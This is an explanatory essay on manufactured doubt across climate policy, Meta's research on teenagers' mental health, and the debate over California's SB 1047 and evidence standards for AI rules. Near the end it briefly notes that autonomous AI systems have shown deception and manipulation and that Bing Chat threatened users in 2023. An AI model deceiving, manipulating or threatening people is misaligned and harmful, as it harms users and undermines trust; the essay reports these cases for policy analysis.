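Cost and politics would have slowed climate policy even without a campaign. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not dispute the science, and it passed nine months before the petroleum institute's plan leaked. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011. Oil companies also lobbied openly on cost, an argument that does not depend on disputing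 the science.

Some evidence suggests that doubt also mattered. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to a group of senators that he opposed Kyoto because it exempted most of the world and would hurt the economy. In the same letter he declined to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, citing "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". State Department briefing notes from that year contain thanks to the Global Climate Coalition and a message to its members that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of their input, but they don't identify which of their arguments had persuaded him.

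One of the few numerical estimates concerns a 2009 bill to cap American emissions. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode calculated that lobbying on both sides lowered its chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. That effect is substantial, but it includes every kind of lobbying, and the bill would have had a 45 per cent chance of failing without any. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the effect of doubt about the science over the whole period. The campaign probably contributed to the decades of delay, but the evidence does not support blaming it for most of them.

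### The 2025 Energy Department report

The Clean Air Act does not require proof of harm before the EPA regulates emissions from new vehicles. The agency must regulate them if they contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, according to the text reproduced in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). The Supreme Court held in 2007 that this rule could cover greenhouse gases, and that the EPA could not refuse to decide merely because some uncertainty remained. In December 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger the public. As Daly (2026) explains in *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*, this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for nearly all federal climate rules under the Act.

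In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five researchers well known for disagreeing with mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that others had overstated the danger. The EPA cited their work when it proposed withdrawing the endangerment finding.

More than 85 scientists responded that September with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the five of misrepresenting studies and choosing data selectively. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the evidence separately and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that later research had strengthened it. The five were right that some recent climate models predict too much warming, but mainstream scientists had already said so and adjusted for it.

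A federal court also found that the group had violated transparency laws, according to a court filing quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). The ruling was procedural and settled no scientific question. The five had held their views for years and may well be sincere. The department misled readers mainly by choosing people from only one side.

### The withdrawal of the endangerment finding

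The EPA withdrew the finding on 12 February 2026 and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. President Trump called climate change "a giant scam" at the announcement, but Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* that the agency had dropped its scientific argument from the final rule. The EPA states in a footnote to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that it did not rely on the Energy Department report. It now mainly argues that the law covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. If the courts accept this argument, better evidence about warming will not restore the rules.

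The EPA also argued that the standards were futile. Assuming that the climate models were valid, it calculated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only 0.037°C by 2100, about a quarter of the variation in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025. Halving those emissions would reduce warming by about 0.019°C.

Emissions can do harm even if their effect is too small to detect in the temperature record. In 2009 the EPA attributed 4.3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to American vehicles. The world's emissions divide into about 23 shares of that size, and if regulators dismissed each one as too small to matter, they would never regulate any of them. Still, one country cannot stop climate change by regulating its cars, and the EPA could reasonably ask whether so small a reduction is worth the cost.

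A coalition including Massachusetts and California has challenged the repeal. Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending on 19 November 2026. In July, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the repeal because the EPA had based its futility argument on a new analysis that the public had not seen. Carmakers have asked the court not to bring the standards back in the meantime. Guillén (2026) reports in *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* that they say complying would be difficult and warn that they might have to restrict sales of petrol cars.

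The repeal has also complicated the oil companies' defence in another case. Boulder, a city in Colorado, and the surrounding county are suing Suncor and ExxonMobil under state law for damage from climate change. The companies told the Supreme Court in October 2026 that federal law rules out such claims, and the Justice Department supports them. In its brief, the department called the EPA the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gas emissions. Yet the EPA now says it has no authority to regulate those from vehicles. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) quotes lawyers who think the government cannot hold both positions. The Court may still decide that it is too early to hear the appeal, which would leave unresolved whether federal law rules out such claims.

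## Meta and the evidence on teenagers' mental health

Exxon's scientists had to forecast harm decades ahead, whereas social media companies can observe their users every day. Teenagers' mental health has already declined in the United States and several other countries, but researchers disagree about the cause. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops AI models and lobbies on AI laws, so its conduct is more directly relevant to the AI industry than an oil company's. Lawsuits have made some of Meta's internal documents public.

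### The disputed cause

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Teenagers who use social media heavily are somewhat more likely to be depressed, but this may be because depression leads teenagers to spend more time on their phones. A writer quoted in the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) thinks no one can say which explanation is right.

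Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early years, when the site opened to one American college after another. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges that did not yet have it. Mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, by about 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation is how far people typically are from the average). Students did not choose when Facebook reached their college, so the result cannot be explained by unhappy students being more likely to join. But these students were older than most of the teenagers in the current dispute, and they used a much simpler site.

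On the other side, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and could not statistically distinguish the average effect from zero. His estimate of about 0.09 standard deviations was almost the same as in the college study. In a commentary listed on The Anxious Generation's *Tech and Society Lab at NYU*, Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch argued that nobody should use Ferguson's analysis to inform the debate. Jané (2024) countered in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response* that the two had misunderstood how such analyses work, though Jané also thinks social media probably has an effect on average.

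An effect of that size could still matter. Suppose 10 per cent of teenagers are depressed, and social media worsens every teenager's mood by 0.09 standard deviations. If moods follow a bell curve, the share past the same cut-off for depression rises to about 11.7 per cent. In a country with 20 million teenagers, that is more than 300,000 extra cases. But that increase is far too small to explain the steep rise in depression that Haidt describes.

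An expert committee of the National Academies found "small effects and weak associations" in the research linking social media to health. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has studied adolescents for 25 years, cites that finding against Haidt in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026). She thinks violence, school stress and poverty predict mental health problems better than social media does. She also points out that deaths of American parents from guns and drug overdoses more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. Meta cites the same National Academies report on its website, where it highlights the chapter on the benefits of social media.

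### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, an experiment that measured the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*. By some accounts, they also gave up Instagram. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result.

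The public learned of this in November 2025 from a court filing by lawyers for American school districts, which Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Meta says it halted a flawed pilot, according to Particle's *Unredacted Filings Allege Meta Shelved Study Showing Mental Health Gains*. In Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), a Meta spokesman said the full record would show that the company had researched the issues that matter most and made real changes to protect teenagers.

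Meta may have had a reasonable objection to the pilot. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say that they do. A week away from work also makes many people happier, but that does not show that work causes mental illness. But if Meta wanted to know whether Facebook harmed its users' mental health, it could have repeated the experiment with a better design.

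Meta did take part in a much larger experiment than Project Mercury. Before the 2020 election, it worked with outside academics who paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The results, published in 2025, showed small improvements in mood of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Other economists had reported a similar result for Facebook in 2020. Unlike DuPont's blood tests, Project Mercury was therefore not unique evidence, and Meta did not block all research of this kind. The unpublished pilot still fits a pattern of selective publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list published Meta research in which Facebook helps people cope with grief, improves their well-being and is linked with longer life. These findings may all be true, but readers who see only the favourable studies will overestimate the benefits.

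In September 2021, the former employee Frances Haugen leaked Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenagers, and the coverage damaged the company. That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked his senior managers whether the company should stop studying harm to users' mental health, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026). If companies are liable only for harm they knew about, they may have another reason not to study it.

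Egypt Independent describes an internal proposal to audit Facebook's products, in which researchers hoped to find and change problematic features such as autoplaying video and endless scrolling. A related document on publicity listed an opportunity to "preempt any regulations" as another benefit of the audit.

### The rulings on lawyers' advice

American law keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer confidential unless the client uses the lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. Courts in Washington, DC and California have disagreed about whether this "crime-fraud exception" applies to advice that Meta's lawyers gave its researchers.

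| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | The exception applies, and Meta must hand over four documents |
| January 2026 | Federal court in Northern California | The exception does not apply, but Meta must produce complete versions of edited documents |
| 18 May 2026 (unsealed 2 June) | Federal court in Northern California | The exception does not apply to messages about a slide deck, but Meta must produce other versions of the deck |
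| 16 July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | Declines to overturn the Superior Court's order |

The four documents in the Washington case date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams describes them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

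Williams found "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so. She applied a version of the exception that covers other serious misconduct as well as crime and fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reported that Meta called the conversations routine and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings. Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026) reported that Williams refused Meta's request to reconsider and accused the company of "sleight of hand".

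The appeals court found no adequate basis for intervening, but that does not establish that Williams was right. Meta had asked for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order to a lower court that requires much more than an ordinary error. The appeals court would have granted it only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta because it thought Williams had expanded the exception, describes the decision in similarly limited terms.

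Yuan (2026) reported in *Meta didn’t engage in evidence destruction in social media case* that the federal court in California ruled that Meta had not tried to destroy evidence when it edited internal documents about its effects on young people. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang also rejected a later attempt by several state attorneys general to pierce Meta's privilege claims over a slide deck that Meta's lawyers had wanted changed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

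The two courts' conclusions conflict less than they first appear to. Neither denied that lawyers had urged changes to research documents, but they disagreed about whether this was misconduct. In civil cases, federal courts in California also generally require a showing that the exception more likely than not applies, which is a higher standard than probable cause. If the original versions survive, the other side can compare them with the edited ones, which weakens the claim that editing destroyed evidence. No such comparison is possible if lawyers stop researchers from doing a study at all.

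### The notes on Haidt and the National Academies

The next set of documents came from the federal litigation in California, not the Washington case. In September 2026 a federal judge told Meta to recheck whether 300 documents were confidential. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege. On 23 October, unredacted documents appeared on the public docket of the federal court in Northern California. The judge's order probably led to their release.

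Meta's documents include notes of a meeting at which staff discussed how to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt and "turn against" him, as Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported. Curtiss Cobb, a senior research executive with a doctorate in sociology, appears to have asked, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" One participant hoped to "get Gellman to write a take-down piece", apparently meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman. Auerbach (2026), in *Meta’s Jonathan Haidt ‘smear campaign’ is Big Tech overreach*, points out that Cobb and others at the meeting belonged to Meta's research staff, not its top leadership.

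The documents also cover Meta's plans for a review by the National Academies. According to O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, Meta aimed to get credit for proposing the review and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If Meta could not influence that review enough, it planned to work with another group and make sure it did not evaluate product features. Even honest reviewers cannot find harm from a feature such as endless scrolling if their review excludes it.

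O'Connor, a philosopher of science who has co-written work with Bak-Coleman, is a critic of the industry, but some of the words she quotes are hard to interpret innocently. After lawyers stopped research on young people's mental health, one researcher asked whether they would approve a study "if the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". The researcher may have been joking or frustrated, but such a study could find only benefits.

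The notes show what Meta's staff wanted, but not that anyone carried out the plan against Haidt. Heer (2026) reports in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* that Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt or Haidt's work. Odgers says Meta does not fund her research and never approached her to influence her public statements. Heer found no direct reference to her in the notes.

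The technology researcher danah boyd also denies taking money to disagree with Haidt, and writes in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (boyd, 2026) that many scholars who disagree with him knew nothing about Meta's plan. boyd has worked for technology companies, though never for Meta, and calls Meta "unethical to the core", so boyd would be an unlikely ally. The plan may still have damaged the debate by casting suspicion on Haidt's critics who reached their views independently.

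The notes are good evidence of intent, the first part of the definition of manufactured doubt. The second part, doubt beyond what the evidence supports, is harder to establish here because independent researchers have serious objections to Haidt's argument. Tobacco companies after 1964 had no comparable objections to cite. Meta could therefore have planned a campaign to spread an opinion that turns out to be correct.

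### How a study's design can favour a null result

A null result is a finding of no statistically significant effect. The effect may be absent, or the study may be too weak to detect it. Suppose social media worsens mood by 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment with 100 people in each group would detect this only about one time in ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group. A sponsor who wanted a null result could make one more likely by funding small studies.

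The choice of statistical threshold matters too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from research on the 2020 election. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. This means that if leaving had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

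But the researchers had tested several outcomes, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If someone tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the platform affects none of them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The researchers therefore adjusted for the number of tests, which raised the p-value for the fall in Trump votes from 0.015 to 0.076, and they reported the fall as not significant.

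Meta used a significance threshold of 0.1 in its published internal research on the benefits of Facebook for well-being. The election result would have been significant at that threshold, even after the adjustment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to this difference in treatment. The comparison does not show that anyone chose the stricter test to hide an effect, because the adjustment was good practice and the two studies had different teams and aims. But readers need to know the thresholds to compare "significant" benefits with "not significant" harms.

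Researchers can hardly find anyone who has never used a platform, so most experiments ask people to give one up for a few weeks. That is too short to test for harm that builds up over years, and everyone around the participants keeps using the platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare someone who leaves social media alone to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. If Instagram changes how a whole school treats people's looks, a pupil who deletes the app is still affected by that change. The pupil may also miss out on friends' plans, which could make quitting look worse than it would be if everyone quit together.

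Researchers can also choose what to measure. Twitter, now X, studied whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misinformation. It measured sharing only after a note had appeared, and found a meaningful reduction. Most of the sharing happened before the notes appeared, so they reduced the total much less. A company can try several such designs in private before it announces one, and outsiders who see only the final plan cannot tell whether it did.

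### Industry ties in leading journals

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured how many social media researchers have links to the companies they study. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for any of them, or collaborated with their staff. They counted only ties within the period the journal asks authors to disclose, which ranges from three to five years.

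They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers (95 per cent credible range 43 to 55). Readers could have discovered a link from the paper itself in only 20 per cent of cases. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie. Thirty-four per cent of the academic editors also had one, as did about 30 per cent of the reviewers whose names were public.

A paper counts as having a tie if at least one of its authors has one, so half of papers had ties although only 21 per cent of authors did. If ties were scattered at random, 61 per cent of papers with four authors would include at least one author with a tie. But ties were concentrated in a small group, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total years of funding and collaboration.

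The definition of a tie is broad enough that a new paper about Twitter can count as tied if one of its authors once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee. But the study probably also misses some ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded the editors. The sample covers only a few prestigious journals, where papers with exclusive company data may be more common than elsewhere.

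More importantly, the study does not establish a funding effect, because it did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. Papers on mental health were about as likely to have ties as papers in the sample overall. Ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users, and rarer in research on how platforms work. This could mean that the industry is steering attention away from its products, or only that researchers who study users have more reason to work with companies. Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention from other scientists, journalists and policymakers, perhaps because company data made them more interesting.

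### The 2026 trials

In late March 2026, jurors in New Mexico decided that Meta's treatment of children as customers was "unconscionable". The same spring, a jury in California held Meta and YouTube responsible for one girl's addiction to their services, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026). Neither jury had to decide whether social media caused the general decline in teenagers' mental health, because the New Mexico case was about how Meta treated children and the California case was about one person.

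Causation is more of an obstacle for the school districts, which want compensation for their spending on students' problems. The platforms argued that the districts had to show how much particular students used each service. In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the districts replied that this standard was too strict and that they did not have to rule out every other possible cause. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the two sides also disputed whether anyone can separate the harm done by a feature from the harm done by the posts it displays. In January 2026 the federal judge seemed sceptical about dismissing the claims and called these "classic" factual disputes for a jury, according to Law360's news page on the litigation, *In re*.

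In August, after Meta failed to get an emergency delay, a federal jury began hearing the states' claims that the company had hidden social media's harms. The California Attorney General accused Meta of designing a dangerous product, knowing it was dangerous, and lying about it. Later that month Meta settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion, Law360 reported, but a settlement does not decide whether the product caused the harm. The amount is about one month of Meta's revenue, while DuPont's settlement with the EPA cost it six days of PFOA revenue.

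Some governments have restricted social media without waiting for researchers to agree. Australia began banning under-16s from it in December 2025, and France and Malaysia have since passed bans. Waiting for better evidence would have exposed millions more children to harm if Haidt is right. But if Odgers and boyd are right, the bans will do little about the main causes of teenagers' distress and may cut some of them off from help. boyd has worked with Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, and warns that some teenagers who contact it would lose "an essential lifeline" if they lost their phones.

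## AI safety bills and the argument that the harms are theoretical

Teenagers had been using social media for well over a decade by the time juries and legislators acted against it. AI safety bills, by contrast, target disasters that have never happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The first big dispute over whether a state should regulate AI companies on that basis began in 2024 with a California bill, SB 1047. Some opponents called the harms theoretical, much as Paul Hahn of American Tobacco had asked for proof in 1953. They had a better case than Hahn, because researchers had no equivalent of the studies of lung cancer patients and tar-painted mice that had linked smoking to cancer. AI companies mostly gave other reasons for opposing the bill.

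### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote California Senate Bill 1047 to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations. According to Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, the bill's main requirement was that developers test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and, if it could, take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. "Critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

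The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor and be able to shut down any copy of the model in their possession. Developers would have submitted their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

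Unlike new medicines, AI models would not have needed approval before sale under the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) supported the bill as the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. An earlier version had been stricter. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. The version that reached the governor required "reasonable care", a standard the law already applies to drivers and doctors.

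### Who called the harms theoretical

In August 2024, the technology trade association NetChoice and seven other groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill (NetChoice, 2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wrote that nobody had ever misused one of these models to cause mass casualties. They called the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real", although that damage was also a forecast, since the bill had not become law.

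Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, had made a similar argument in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She urged the legislature to put the bill aside for "further study". She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and that the bill neglected harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination and deepfakes. In a footnote she cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on openly available models. They had concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure the added risk, which is different from finding that the risk is small.

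Lofgren accepted weaker evidence for her economic forecast. She warned that companies might leave California or withhold their models, citing Meta's decision not to release one in Europe. That decision is a reasonable ground for concern, but Wiener had similar evidence for the weapons risk, including the opinion of an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had become "quite good" within a year.

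Some of Lofgren's objections did not depend on the lack of past disasters. She pointed out that the bill relied on safety standards that did not exist yet, so companies could not be sure how to comply. Wiener replied that a federal agency had already published a detailed draft, and that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still opposed the bill after Wiener amended it. They argued that people could publish a model in another state and Californians could still download it, and that governments should instead control the physical materials needed for a weapon. But they supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers, and they praised a new requirement for public reports because it would reveal more about the models' "true risks". A campaign to keep those risks in doubt would have opposed these two provisions most strongly.

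### What the companies argued

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024), a venture capital firm, had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. It argued that the bill's cost threshold would soon cover start-ups, that managers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and that the bill would discourage open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states.

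The firm called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because other laws already prohibit biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But those laws mainly punish attackers, and they do not require a company to check whether its product would help one.

OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but treated the weapons risk as a national security matter that federal agencies could handle better than California. It quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might leave the state, but not her doubts about the evidence. Repeating those doubts would have been awkward, since OpenAI had itself identified help with weapons as a potential threat from its models.

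Business groups took similar positions. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were "critical", but objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability regardless of fault. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that often warns of catastrophe, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

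These arguments can still serve a company's interests. OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead of California, but Wiener pointed out that Congress had passed almost no major technology law in decades. If Congress keeps failing to act, a company that defeats state laws stays unregulated without ever having to dispute the science.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

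The possible danger from small models is a reason to regulate more of them. In a press release from his California Senate office, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

Newsom also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work on this with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should be based on empirical data.

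### What follows from a clean record

NetChoice and its allies were right that no such attack had happened, but it does not follow that developers should owe no duty of care. A driver who has never hit anyone still has to drive carefully. Their argument needs another premise, and they did not make clear in their letters what it was.

When the groups wrote, ChatGPT had been available for only 21 months. That was too short a time to conclude that a disaster was unlikely because none had happened, if that was their reasoning. If AI caused a mass-casualty attack once every ten years on average, there would be an 84 per cent chance of seeing none in 21 months. Even at one every two years, the chance would be 42 per cent. Later models are also more capable, so the record of earlier ones is weak evidence of their safety. This does not show that attacks are likely.

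Another view is that governments should wait for the first disaster before acting, which would be a proof-of-harm rule. Such a rule can work fairly well for a product like ephedra, which injures people one at a time, so a regulator can notice the problem early, but it works badly if the first case could kill thousands of people. That is why Newsom refused to wait.

The most defensible premise is that the duty would cost more than it saved. Suppose complying costs developers $50 million a year in total and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. The law would then pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of an attack by half a percentage point. Lofgren and Eshoo gave reasons to think it would achieve less, since a state law could not keep dangerous models out of California. That is a serious argument about how well the law would work, but the absence of past attacks does little to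 support it.

### The study in the joint letter

To support their claim, NetChoice and the other groups quoted what they called independent academic research, which had concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat to humanity. They took the sentence from a news site's summary, which closely matches the University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024).

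Researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt studied "emergent abilities", skills that large models show without explicit training. Some people feared that dangerous skills, such as planning, might appear unexpectedly. After thousands of experiments, the researchers concluded that the models could not really reason. They attributed the models' success to memory, fluency and in-context learning, the ability to complete a task by following examples in the prompt.

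SB 1047 was mainly about a different danger, that people would misuse models. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would give the model explicit instructions, which the researchers had found models follow well. The university noted that people could still misuse the technology, and Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, added that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The eight groups had just been discussing misuse by third parties, so the study did not support their point.

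One of the researchers, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, did agree with them about policy. He thought it premature to regulate on the basis of existential threats. *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) again urged governments to focus on existing problems such as fake news. He reached this view through his own research, and nothing suggests that a company prompted him to take it.

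The researchers also predicted that larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, but that prediction has failed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews research on newer "reasoning models", which are trained by rewarding good answers and work through problems in steps. It also describes an experiment on the internal workings of models from three families as they solved abstract puzzles. The models turned the puzzles' symbols into variables, as in algebra, and the experimenters could identify these variables with over 98 per cent accuracy, even for symbols they had not used before. Berti and colleagues warn that more autonomous systems have also developed harmful behaviours, including deception and manipulation.

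Tayyar Madabushi now defends a narrower claim. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) argue that text-only models extrapolate from their training data, with the prompt directing them to the relevant parts. They explicitly exclude agents, systems that use tools and act over many steps. Even if they are right about text-only models, their argument does not cover many of the systems that companies now sell.

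### The case for a high standard of evidence

Researchers have also argued about how much evidence AI laws need. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. *AI Snake Oil*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further and calls estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes these arguments and replies to them.

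Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a dangerous pathogen. If two would succeed with a search engine and three with an AI model, the model adds one success, and a law on AI can prevent only that one. A regulator who counts all three will overestimate what the law can achieve.

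The comparison with climate change also gives reason to be cautious about AI forecasts. In 1982 Exxon's scientists could calculate future warming from known physics, and people were already burning fossil fuels. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of how AI might cause a catastrophe. If legislators misjudge the danger, an early law could burden the wrong companies for years.

But if nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can say it is low. SB 1047's testing duty also did not depend on such an estimate. It would have required developers to check what their models could do, which they can measure.

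Another problem with Casado's standard is that someone has to run experiments to find the marginal risk, and the developers control access to their strongest models. If they don't have to test a model, and the state may not act until tests show a marginal risk, they can avoid regulation by not testing. DuPont benefited from a similar arrangement when its executives refused to pay for a study of PFOA.

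### Evidence-seeking rules

Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence it requires. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. A good safety record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

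They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require tests, records and labels, because these produce the missing evidence.

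Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. Governments could require developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, allow outside risk assessments, and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Meta's researchers received such advice about dangers to teenagers. Casper and colleagues would require AI developers to keep such records and let courts compare a developer's precautions with those of its rivals, so that a company that had looked for danger would be better off than one that had not.

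Andreessen Horowitz had already objected to such rules in a letter, predicting that lawyers would tell start-ups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the lists useless. The firm cited research in which too much financial disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is a light burden compared with a ban, and that the largest developers have already promised to do some of this work. That answers the complaint about the burden for the largest companies, but not the concern that regulators might learn little from the documents.

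### Old quotations and undisclosed ties

Casper and colleagues also present the call for more evidence as part of a "Deny and Delay Playbook". They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which come from the AI debate. One is from a cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 2024 letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress, and one from a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer argued against drastic action on climate change.

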